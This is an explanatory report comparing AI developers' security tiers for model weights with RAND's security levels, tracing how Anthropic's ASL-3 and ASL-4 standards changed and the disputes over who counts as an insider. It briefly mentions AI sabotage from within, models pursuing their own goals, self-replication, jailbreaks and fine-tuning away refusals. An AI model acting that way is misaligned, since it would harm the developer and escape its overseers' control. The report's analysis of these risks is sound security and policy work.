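# AI developers' security tiers for model weights and how they compare with the RAND levels and other external standards

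## What is a security tier, and what are the RAND levels?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Many of them publish safety policies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Part of such a policy sets out how hard a model must be to steal once it can do certain dangerous things. A security tier is one grade on that scale of protection. Anthropic wrote its own tiers. Google DeepMind relies on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, where Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, defined five levels of protection against five classes of attacker. Some other developers describe only the result they are aiming for. The RAND scale is the closest the field has to a common measure, though RAND did not build it as a standard.

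### What a thief gets

The tiers protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and then uses to turn inputs into outputs. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage. RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments that add up to about 750 words). Someone who copies the weights pays to run the model but not to train it. The thief also needs computers and the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network before training, but may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

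Theft also removes the developer's safeguards. Some of these work only while the model runs on the developer's own machines, where the company can filter prompts and answers, have staff look for patterns of abuse, and close accounts. The stolen file doesn't include these protections, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes such filters as trivial to disable for anyone who holds the weights. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests. A thief can undo the refusals with a little work by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, rated the loss of safeguards as worse than the loss of intellectual property, and added that the developer also loses any say over who uses the model and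 for what.

Some developers release weights for anyone to download, which provides evidence of what a thief could do with stolen ones. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes numerous cases in which people fine-tuned these open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to switch off their safeguards. Researchers are trying to make refusals survive fine-tuning, so that removing them would take something closer to a full retraining, but the methods are not yet robust. Developers also cannot recall copies of the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the spread of risk from released weights as irreversible, and the same is true of a stolen copy that someone posts online. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and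 it cited press reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral.

Open-weight models can also reduce the need for protection, because stealing a model adds little danger if a free one can already do the same things. Nevo and colleagues therefore list the availability of comparable capabilities as a factor in choosing a level of protection. In late 2025, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by less than a year.

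That is one reason developers tie protection to capability instead of guarding every model equally. Another is that stronger measures slow researchers down, and few people would accept that for a model that can do no great harm. Bengio and colleagues call this an "if-then commitment". If a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability, the developer applies a given set of safeguards. Nevo and colleagues thought that most of their urgent recommendations would take about a year for a company that made them a priority, and that measures against the most capable attackers might take five. A developer that waits until a model crosses the threshold to start work will therefore have the model well before the safeguards are ready.

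### The parts of a tier

Developers word their tiers very differently, but a reader can take any of them apart into the same five pieces.

- A trigger, usually a capability threshold. This is the level of dangerous ability, for example in helping a novice make a biological weapon, at which the tier starts to apply. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) criticises companies for setting these thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification, so that outsiders often cannot compare or audit them.
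- The attackers the tier covers. A developer can name them by type (criminals, employees, governments) or by the resources they bring.
- What the developer has to do. This may be a list of controls, such as hardware login keys or a cap on the number of people who can reach the weights. It may instead be an outcome, such as making theft by a certain attacker unlikely. An auditor can tick off controls. An outcome leaves the developer free to choose the means and leaves the auditor with a judgement to make.
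- Exclusions. A pledge to stop insiders shrinks a good deal if the small print removes some employees from the definition of an insider.
- A check on compliance. Someone has to establish whether the developer has met the tier, and that could be its own security team, its board, an outside auditor or a regulator. A separate RAND study of how governments enforce security in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors treats verification as an element in its own right, distinct from the security requirements themselves.

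RAND's scale sets out the attackers each level should defend against and the controls for doing so. It has no trigger for when a model needs a given level, because Nevo and colleagues leave that decision to companies and governments. It also has no procedure for certifying that a company has reached a level.

### Five classes of attacker

For the 2024 report RAND interviewed 32 experts, among them security staff at frontier AI companies and national security officials, and worked from attackers towards defences. The team first sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. It then identified 38 distinct ways of getting at weights, in nine categories that run from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in, and estimated how feasible each one was for each class. Nevo and colleagues define each class by the most it can bring to a single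 operation:

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
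| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access. Alternatively, an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from a range of professions, including espionage | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
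| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | The same state resources, plus infrastructure and access built up over decades |

A class describes an operation rather than the organisation behind it. A skilled criminal gang runs an OC2 operation when it scans the internet for any careless company, and an OC3 operation when it spends months on one target. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations those nations care about most. So a developer that promises or disclaims protection from "state actors" hasn't specified whether it means OC4 or OC5 operations.

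The main difference between OC3 and OC4 is that an OC4 attacker has a government's powers. Its agents need not fear arrest at home, and it can tap telephone and data networks. Its budget is only ten times larger, whereas budgets grow a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. The budgets understate what states can do, because an intelligence agency that has already paid for a way into common software can use it again at little extra cost.

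OC3 is unusual among the classes because it combines two very different attackers, a disgruntled employee and a crime syndicate. Nevo and colleagues grouped them because a robust defence against either takes a comparable level of investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. A developer that has defended only against outsiders can therefore still be exposed to insiders in OC3.

### Five levels of protection

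Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, corresponds to the attacker class with the same number. The levels are cumulative, and for each one RAND gives a benchmark that lists the minimum controls a system at that level would probably need.

An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs. Its benchmark is ordinary good practice: multifactor login, restricted access rights, best-effort encryption, and the physical security of a commercial cloud provider. An SL2 system should stop most professional opportunists. The developer keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, holds the encryption keys in a dedicated system, tracks every copy on its network, and brings in outside reviewers. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

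SL3 adds protection against insiders and organised crime. At this level, authorised staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The developer also runs a programme to detect insider threats, hires an elite outside team to test its systems by attacking them, and builds two independent layers of security so that a single failure does not expose the weights.

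SL4 is meant to withstand most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies. At critical points, the developer builds its key protections into specialised hardware instead of trusting software or ordinary hardware. One such protection caps the rate at which data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, the cap makes them slow to steal. At an arbitrary cap of one megabyte per second, a terabyte would take more than eleven days to get out, which gives the defenders time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure incredibly useful and little burden to legitimate users, while others thought it ineffective and very burdensome for them. SL4 also includes confidential computing, which shields data even while a processor is working on it, and raises the number of independent layers to four.

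At SL5 the weights sit on a completely isolated network except when the model is in production use, everyone with physical access has a supervisor present, and there are eight layers of security. RAND words the goal more cautiously than at lower levels, saying that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations, and in 2024 it judged the level out of reach. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts the scale to research know-how, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns the top level into detailed requirements.

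### A ten-person gang

An operation by ten experienced criminal hackers to steal one company's weights and sell them would meet every criterion for OC3 if they had eight months, $600,000, their own malware and servers, and no insider at the company.

Nevo and colleagues roughly estimate such a group's chances of success at separate steps of an attack on an average technology company, which is protected to about SL1. Tricking an employee into giving something away has a better than 80 per cent chance of success, and so does widening a small foothold into broader access. Finding and using a software flaw unknown to the vendor (a zero-day) has a 60 to 80 per cent chance, compared with 20 to 40 per cent for a lone OC2 professional. Bribery also has a 60 to 80 per cent chance, compared with at most 20 per cent for the lone professional. Each estimate covers only one useful step towards the weights,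 and a real theft would combine several, but SL1 is still clearly too weak to stop such a group.

SL2 makes theft harder for the gang. Hardware keys make stolen passwords less useful, and breaking into an engineer's laptop no longer yields the weights because they are not stored there. But the gang has months and a budget, so it can look for an engineer with debts to bribe, and SL2 does not protect against someone with authorized access. At SL3, the bribed engineer can run the model, but the software does not let them copy the weights. Getting around that restriction takes a colleague's approval or an attack on the interface, despite monitoring for such attempts and a second layer of defense. SL3 is the lowest level that should stop the gang. If a government gave the same ten people legal cover and access to intercepted communications, they would start to resemble OC4, and SL3 would no longer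 be enough.

A security level that "should stop" an operation will only likely do so, and RAND puts no percentage on "likely". If SL3 defeated nine out of ten such operations (an invented figure) and five gangs tried independently, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

### Goal and benchmark

Each RAND level pairs a goal, which is to stop a class of attacker, with a benchmark, which is a list of controls that experts thought would roughly achieve it. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, calls the benchmarks "preliminary" in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, and RAND describes them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

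The benchmark lists match the levels' goals only loosely, as the way RAND built them shows. RAND started by placing the defence against each attack at the lowest level whose attacker class scored above 1 out of 5 for feasibility. Side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from things like a machine's electrical emissions, score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 2 for OC4, so the first defences against leaked emissions appear in the SL4 benchmark. But a score of 1 still allows a chance of success of up to 20 per cent. RAND then adjusted the lists in rounds of consultation, without a strict formula. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed only over details of SL3. Above that they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 controls would hold off every existing attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Completing a benchmark is therefore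 weaker evidence at higher levels that the goal has been reached.

A company could implement every control on the SL3 list and still lose its weights because someone left a spare copy on a poorly guarded server, while another could skip several controls and be safe because it addressed the same risks in other ways. It therefore matters whether a developer has committed to a level's goal or to its list of controls, and developers do separate the two. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's explanation that its alignment with RAND refers to the goals and principles "rather than the benchmarks", and calls the company's qualifier "generally aligned" vague. There are decent reasons to prefer the goal, since it leaves room for better methods and RAND told security teams to adapt its lists to their own circumstances. However, a commitment to the goal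 alone gives outsiders nothing concrete to check. A developer could also adopt the controls without promising that they will stop any particular attacker.

A developer that has pledged to stop OC3 attackers must improve its security as they become more capable, while one that has pledged only the 2024 list of SL3 controls need not. RAND scored what attackers could do in 2024, and Nevo and colleagues flagged several attacks, including social engineering, as likely to change very quickly. They did not flag the search for zero-days, but a year later Thiergart reported that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find one in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run on. Bengio and colleagues describe criminals and state-linked groups already using AI tools in their operations. Ten people with a million dollars, RAND's OC3 attackers, can now do more than they could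 when RAND drew up its table.

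## What did Anthropic's ASL security standards require from 2023 to 2025?

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, while RAND was still preparing its report. It called its tiers AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely after the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when they handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic revised the policy three times over the next twenty months. The goal of ASL-2, the default tier, was always to stop opportunistic attackers. The ASL-3 standard changed considerably, and Anthropic left most of ASL-4 to be defined later.

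| Version | What ASL-3 security had to achieve | Insiders under ASL-3 | What triggered ASL-3 security | ASL-4 security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Non-state attackers unlikely to steal the weights, and states unable to without significant expense | Covered, with no stated exception | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of self-replication | A sketch: theft prohibitively costly for states |
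| 2.0, October 2024 | High protection from most attackers, but not from states that target Anthropic | Covered, except highly sophisticated ones working for a state | Help with weapons of mass destruction for people with basic technical training, or automated AI research | Not yet written; Anthropic expected to need protection from states for automated AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | As in 2.0 | As in 2.0 | The same weapons threshold, or automation of an entry-level researcher's work | Required for dramatic acceleration of AI progress and expected for help to state weapons programmes |
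| 2.2, May 2025 | As in 2.0 | Covered only if they have no access to systems that process the weights | As in 2.1 | As in 2.1 |

### Version 1.0: a list of controls

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into levels and attached "containment measures" to each, which were the safeguards the company needed even to store the weights. ASL-1 models, such as a chess program, needed none. Claude 2, the company's best model at the time, was at ASL-2. For that level, Anthropic committed to review its suppliers' security, log visitors to its offices, tie each employee's access to their job, and keep copies of the weights on a short list of approved systems. It also promised to watch for distillation, in which someone questions a model many times and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic dropped that promise from ASL-2 in 2024, reasoning that models at this level had not reached a harmful threshold.

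Either of two findings would move a model up to ASL-3. The first was that access to it would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The second finding was an early sign that the model could copy itself and survive unaided. The test was a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, such as writing a simple worm that spreads across undefended machines. A model met the threshold if it passed half of the tasks, and one success in ten tries counted as passing a task. A model also qualified if further training at less than 1 per cent of its original training cost would bring out either ability, since someone who stole the model could do that training too.

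The ASL-3 goal was that non-state attackers should be "unlikely to be able to steal model weights" and that states should be unable to steal them "without significant expense". The part about states is weaker than it seems because Anthropic never said how much expense is significant. It is unclear whether the $10 million that RAND allots to a standard state operation would count. A footnote also excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state from the part about non-state attackers.

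Anthropic listed controls for meeting this goal, drawn from RAND's unpublished work. Staff would access the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them. Sensitive actions would need more than one person, and laptops would run only permitted software. The company would search its premises for intruders, set up decoy systems to catch attackers, and maintain an in-house red team with access to its designs and code.

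For ASL-4, Anthropic offered what it called an early guess that theft should be "prohibitively costly for state-level actors", even with help from a significant number of employees and the model itself. That might require several years of preparation and the kind of shielded rooms in which intelligence agencies keep secrets. The guess was not binding, but Anthropic did commit to defining the ASL-4 capabilities, and the tests that would warn of them, before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

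### Version 2.0: the ASL-3 Security Standard

A year later Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the list with a required outcome. "ASL" now meant a set of safeguards instead of a kind of model. Each set had a Deployment Standard against misuse and a Security Standard against theft. Anthropic said it wanted room to adapt its methods as its understanding improved. The seventeen or so controls it planned to use, including fake model weights planted as bait, went on a web page instead, where Anthropic (2026) still labels them "non-binding".

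The ASL-3 Security Standard's aim is for Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic put these attackers in scope:

- hacktivists, terrorist organisations, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups
- corporate espionage teams
- the company's own employees, subject to a footnote
- state-sponsored programmes, so long as they use broad techniques that are not aimed at Anthropic in particular.

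State-sponsored programmes that single out Anthropic, for instance with a novel chain of attacks or by turning an employee, were out of scope. The ten or so non-state groups with state-level resources were also out of scope if they can build new attacks that use zero-days. As in RAND's classes, scope depends on the operation rather than the organisation behind it, so the same intelligence agency can be in scope for one operation and out of scope for another that singles out Anthropic.

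Anthropic excluded these attackers because further testing should confirm that the model would not add meaningfully to the harm they can do. That is plausible for the weapons threshold, since a model that brings a science graduate closer to a biological weapon may add little to what a government with its own laboratories can already do. The argument is weaker if the government is careless with its copy of the model or passes it on.

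To show that it has met the standard, Anthropic has to satisfy four criteria:

1. Threat modelling. The company maps who might attack, what they would want and how they would get to it, following good practice such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. It also says how it will keep the map up to date.
2. Security frameworks. It follows industry standards, and extends them where necessary, to control access to the weights, secure the software and hardware it builds on, and watch for intruders. It expects this to occupy 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. Where appropriate it also aligns with published guidance, and RAND's report is on the list.
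3. Audits. It draws up plans to audit the design and working of its security and to report the findings to management. It expects these to include independent checks and simulated attacks by recognised experts.
4. Third-party environments. It documents how models that run on a partner's machines will meet the other criteria.

None of this quantifies "highly" or "most". The third criterion requires plans for audits, which a company can have before any auditor has found its defences adequate. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision that the standard is met, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy. Anthropic also commits to an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether it followed its procedures.

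If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic wasn't ready, the company could use a stopgap that gave the same assurance, such as an isolated network built only for the weights. Otherwise, it had to delete the weights. It also had to pause the training of any equally or more capable model. However, Anthropic could lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, in which case it would say so and press the US government to regulate.

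The scope lists weakened Anthropic's commitment on state attackers, though the changelog describes them as a clarification. In 2023 Anthropic promised that even an advanced state would have to spend significantly to steal the weights of an ASL-3 model, but in 2024 it made no promise about states that deliberately targeted it.

The triggers also changed. ASL-3 now applied to a model that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science background to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and use them. Anthropic replaced the self-replication trigger with a checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. It aimed to have ASL-3 security ready or nearly ready by the time a model reached that checkpoint. A new AI research threshold applied to a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level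 remote researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI progress. Either ability required at least ASL-3 security, and the company expected to need a higher standard that would protect against attacks by states, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration".

### Version 2.1: a trigger for ASL-4 but no standard

On 31 March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) split these thresholds in two. The old weapons threshold became CBRN-3, and a new threshold, CBRN-4, was the ability to give substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme, for example by raising the abilities of a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists close to those of a world-class state bioweapons team. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 security.

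Anthropic split the research threshold into AI R&D-4, for automating the work of a junior researcher, and AI R&D-5, for dramatically accelerating AI progress. It estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed another 2.8-fold, and improvements after training another 3-fold. Together these multiply to about 35-fold a year. A model would reach AI R&D-5 if two years of such progress happened in one, a gain of roughly a thousandfold (35 × 35).

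AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic described only as protection from theft by state-level adversaries. AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security plus a written argument that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had also expected, though less firmly, to need protection from states for an automated junior researcher. A drawback of the split was that it dropped this expectation.

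Anthropic also dropped its commitment to define the next level's tests before building models at the current one, saying that capability thresholds do not come in neat levels and that the rule added needless complexity. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the online publication Obsolete, accused the company of releasing a model it classed as risky without doing what it had earlier promised. Anthropic replied, correctly, that its policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the 2023 promise also covered the warning tests, which the policy did not contain. A spokesperson also rejected the suggestion that the company could change its commitments at any time, pointing to its defined process for updates.

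Anthropic said it would add details of ASL-4 in a future update, but it had added none by February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the company still commits to at least ASL-3 protections at its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

### The footnote of 14 May 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still lists employees among the attackers in scope, but it changed the footnote specifying which ones. Until then, Anthropic had promised to mitigate "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That scope included an engineer acting alone, however skilled, and an unsophisticated employee recruited by a foreign government.

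In its new form, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) covers only "basic" insider risk and excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. The term "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. A sophisticated insider has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, and a basic insider has neither. An accountant with expert hacking skills but no such access therefore counts as a basic insider. RAND's OC3, by comparison, includes insiders with significant access.

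On its updates page, Anthropic calls this a minor revision, and in the changelog it gives a reason for each ASL-3 threshold. For CBRN-3, the danger is that many people get an unguarded model. Anthropic thinks this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft. The few employees who could steal the weights therefore add little to the risk. For AI R&D-4, the company is mainly worried about an AI system sabotaging it from within, which generally doesn't involve theft.

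The first reason, which is about likelihood, may well be right. But one thief could give large numbers of people an unguarded model by posting the file online. Eight days later, Anthropic wrote that stolen weights would allow the persistent, unrestricted use on which its weapons scenario depends. If theft hardly matters at AI R&D-4, as the second reason implies, it is unclear why that threshold triggers a standard whose stated aim is to prevent theft.

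### Greenblatt's objections

Anthropic announced ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The next day, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) objected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" is not how safety policies should work. He suspected that Anthropic had been in breach of its own policy, the RSP, which requires ASL-3 security as soon as the company cannot rule out that a model needs it. Anthropic would have had little reason to change the standard if its defences had already met the old one at that point.

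Greenblatt did not claim to have shown a breach, and listed several innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep up. It might have found a weakness in a late security assessment and used a stopgap until the policy changed. Or it might have decided only after 14 May that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, which would have left about a week before release. A large part of Greenblatt's concern was that outsiders could not tell which of these was true.

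Another objection concerned how much protection the change removed. Anthropic did not explain what "systems that process model weights" are or say how many employees can reach them. Greenblatt guessed that the phrase covers anyone who can work with the weights other than through a locked-down interface, which could be a large share of the technical staff. If so, the change may also weaken protection from outsiders, because criminal hackers typically break in by taking over an employee's account and using that person's access. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* takes up a separate dispute about the cloud company employees who maintain the machines, and argues that Anthropic's promise to stop corporate espionage covers them.

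Greenblatt wanted AI R&D-4 to trigger ASL-4 security, because ASL-3 security has to be good enough for every model between the ASL-3 and ASL-4 thresholds, including one just short of AI R&D-5. Greenblatt guessed that a model at AI R&D-4 would already speed up AI research by about half, and that Anthropic might not require ASL-4 until the speed-up was about fivefold. Anyone who stole a model in that range could use it to build better ones, so states and careless competitors would have strong reasons to try.

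This is the strongest of the objections, since Anthropic's reasoning in the changelog covers only what the model might do inside the company.

 

Greenblatt also conceded that the ASL-3 standard might be defensible for the weapons threshold alone, that holding Opus 4 at somewhat lower security for a while was not a very big deal, and that other companies had made worse commitments. He acknowledged that Anthropic had published the change and its reasons. In its 22 May announcement, Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders, but set no date or standard for doing so.

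### What Anthropic built for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having concluded that the model crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests, including tasks on acquiring viruses, so the company could no longer rule the threshold out. Anthropic kept the option of going back to ASL-2.

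Anthropic planned its defences around six routes to the weights. Four are ways in: an employee's laptop or phone, a supplier's software, a physical break-in, and the company's cloud systems. The fifth is expanding limited access, and the sixth is getting the data out. More than 100 new controls cover these routes, and the report describes a few of them in detail.

Hardware keys protect logins, because a criminal who tricks someone into typing a password into a fake page still lacks the physical device.

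Two-party approval protects the weights against misuse of any single account. An employee who needs access has to authenticate with a hardware key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. A hacker who has taken over one engineer's account would still have to fool or corrupt a colleague. The same control hinders a dishonest engineer, the kind of insider that the new footnote excludes. Anthropic therefore still had some protection against such insiders, but it no longer had to show that the protection was sufficient.

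Software allowlisting lets employees' devices run only approved programs, so a malicious attachment fails to start even if someone opens it. Anthropic claims only that allowlisting, together with software that watches for suspicious activity, blocks "less sophisticated malware". An attacker who finds a flaw in an approved program can still compromise the device.

To protect its code from tampering, Anthropic added extra reviews, assigned named owners to critical files, and introduced cryptographic signatures that show who made each change. It uses Claude to help review routine changes.

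At the time, 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related jobs, just inside the expected range. Outside auditors had examined the early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic listed remaining work, including "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Some staff or systems could evidently still get around the controls, but the report does not give a number.

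### Slowing down a four-terabyte theft

Anthropic considers its limit on egress bandwidth the most unusual of its controls. RAND puts the same kind of cap on outgoing data at SL4. The limit applies to the last of the six routes, after the other controls have failed. Anthropic describes it as preliminary and has not published the rate, so the numbers here are invented.

Suppose the weights fill 4 terabytes. Copying them out over an uncapped connection of 10 gigabits per second (1,250 megabytes per second) takes about 53 minutes. With a cap of 5 megabytes per second, it takes a little over nine days. A thief who uses the whole allowance for that long is easy to notice, and one who uses only a tenth of it to hide among ordinary traffic needs about three months.

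If the security team needs up to three days to spot a leak and shut it off, the cap has to be below about 15 megabytes per second for a file of this size. The cap also has to be high enough for customers' answers, which leave by the same route. 5 megabytes per second is enough for roughly a thousand 750-word answers every second, but a busier service needs a higher cap, which would also let a thief copy the file out faster.

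A thief could shorten the wait from nine days to less than five by storing each number in the weights less precisely, which would halve the file. If several exits each have their own cap, the thief can use all of them at once, so the limit has to apply to the total. A cap on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk. Anthropic expects the limits to eventually become low enough that stealing the weights undetected is very difficult, even for an attacker who has already broken into much of its network. It says it may eventually have to keep the weights on machines with no outside connection.

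## Who counts as an insider under ASL-3?

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka argued on LessWrong, the online forum he runs, that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy. Two people from Anthropic replied in the comments, and much of the disagreement was about the word "insider", which the policy doesn't define. Under the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic promises protection from corporate espionage teams, but since May 2025 the standard has excluded insiders who can reach the systems that process model weights. Many of those systems belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run Claude for their own cloud customers. Anthropic has promised very little protection from these companies' staff if they count as insiders, and may have promised more than it can deliver if they don't.

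### Habryka's argument

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* starts from the idea that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. The argument then runs as follows:

1. ASL-3 commits Anthropic to being highly protected against corporate espionage teams, and the policy makes no exception for teams at the companies that host Claude.
2. Copies of the weights sit in many ordinary data centres run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
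3. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a team to take the weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It could alter the access logs, or redirect network traffic so that a new copy of the model starts up on a machine of its choosing.
4. A competent team with that kind of access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
5. Anthropic is therefore probably not meeting its standard.

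Step 2 is well supported. Habryka inferred it from the large number of cloud regions where customers can use Claude, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists its main commercial models as available through all three companies' cloud services.

Step 4 is harder to assess. A developer can encrypt weights on a disk or in transit over a network, but an ordinary server has to decrypt them to run the model, and someone who controls the server can try to copy its memory. Anthropic has published a paper on how to make this much harder. Habryka thought that most of the measures in it were not standard practice in data centres, and took its framing and timing as a hint that Anthropic's hosts had not adopted them all, though this is indirect evidence. RAND puts confidential computing, the technique designed for this problem, at SL4, so on Habryka's reading ASL-3 might require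 a defence that RAND doesn't expect at SL3.

Step 1 has a weakness unrelated to insiders. ASL-3 also excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks using zero-days. Habryka replied that stealing weights from your own data centre takes no zero-days, and that if Amazon and Google were on the list, enough other organisations would qualify to push it past ten. But the exclusion depends on what a group can do, even if it doesn't use that ability in a given theft, and Google's researchers regularly find zero-days. Anthropic could have argued on this ground that Google at least was out of scope, but neither of the people who replied did so.

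Habryka did not think such a theft was likely. He estimated about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared the scandal that would follow to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. These estimates help gauge the danger, but they don't affect whether Anthropic meets its standard, because the standard lists kinds of attackers regardless of how likely each is to try. Habryka had long thought the security commitments unrealistically ambitious. He complained that Anthropic had made them and, as he saw it, was not keeping them.

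Habryka also raised a worry that he said he was really not confident about. Anthropic had announced that day that Claude would also run in Microsoft's data centres, which he understood to be less secure than Google's or Amazon's. If so, criminals with no connection to Microsoft might be able to break in and steal the weights. These attackers would be outsiders on any reading, so no definition of "insider" helps Anthropic here. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second such report, Anthropic has since acknowledged the general problem and expects weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing capacity from providers with unevenly mature security.

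### Two replies from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered first. He wrote that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys its models, including cloud environments, and that it had made no exceptions for any of the companies Habryka named. He could not discuss particular partnerships. His reply addresses the worry about Microsoft as far as an assurance can, but it leaves open whether ASL-3 protections are supposed to stop the host itself.

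Habryka asked whether Clinton was confident that none of the hosts could extract the weights, even with an executive's backing, and agreed that Anthropic was in compliance if so. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly by email that the May 2025 change, which took sophisticated insiders out of scope, dealt with the concern. The two answers are consistent only if some people at cloud companies count as insiders. Anthropic can then apply the same standard everywhere, because the standard does not require protection against sophisticated insiders at either Anthropic or the cloud companies.

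Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said outright that the May 2025 change put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He took "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them, and cited a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that he thought supported him. He argued that such people belong in one category because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons and because a company already has a selfish interest in vetting them and keeping their number small.

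Karnofsky also doubted that cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft before AI became far more capable. At the current level of capability, he was mainly worried about individual terrorists and small groups, and thought keeping out most opportunistic attackers was enough. That may be a sensible view of the danger, but ASL-3 would not need to mention corporate espionage if the standard went no further.

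### Does the word stretch that far?

Habryka thought it was "an extreme stretch" to call a cloud company's employees Anthropic's insiders. He asked between 5 and 15 people, many with some background in cybersecurity, as well as Claude and Gemini, and reported that none of them interpreted the policy as Karnofsky did. Answers from his own contacts and two chatbots are weak evidence, and Habryka himself gave only a 75 per cent chance that a neutral third party would agree with him.

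The policy's text is better evidence, and most of it supports Habryka. In version 2.2, Anthropic attached the footnote about insiders to the words "internal employees", and in the changelog it justified the exclusion by saying that few employees could steal a model. The criterion on models that run on partners' machines doesn't mention an exception for the partners' staff either.

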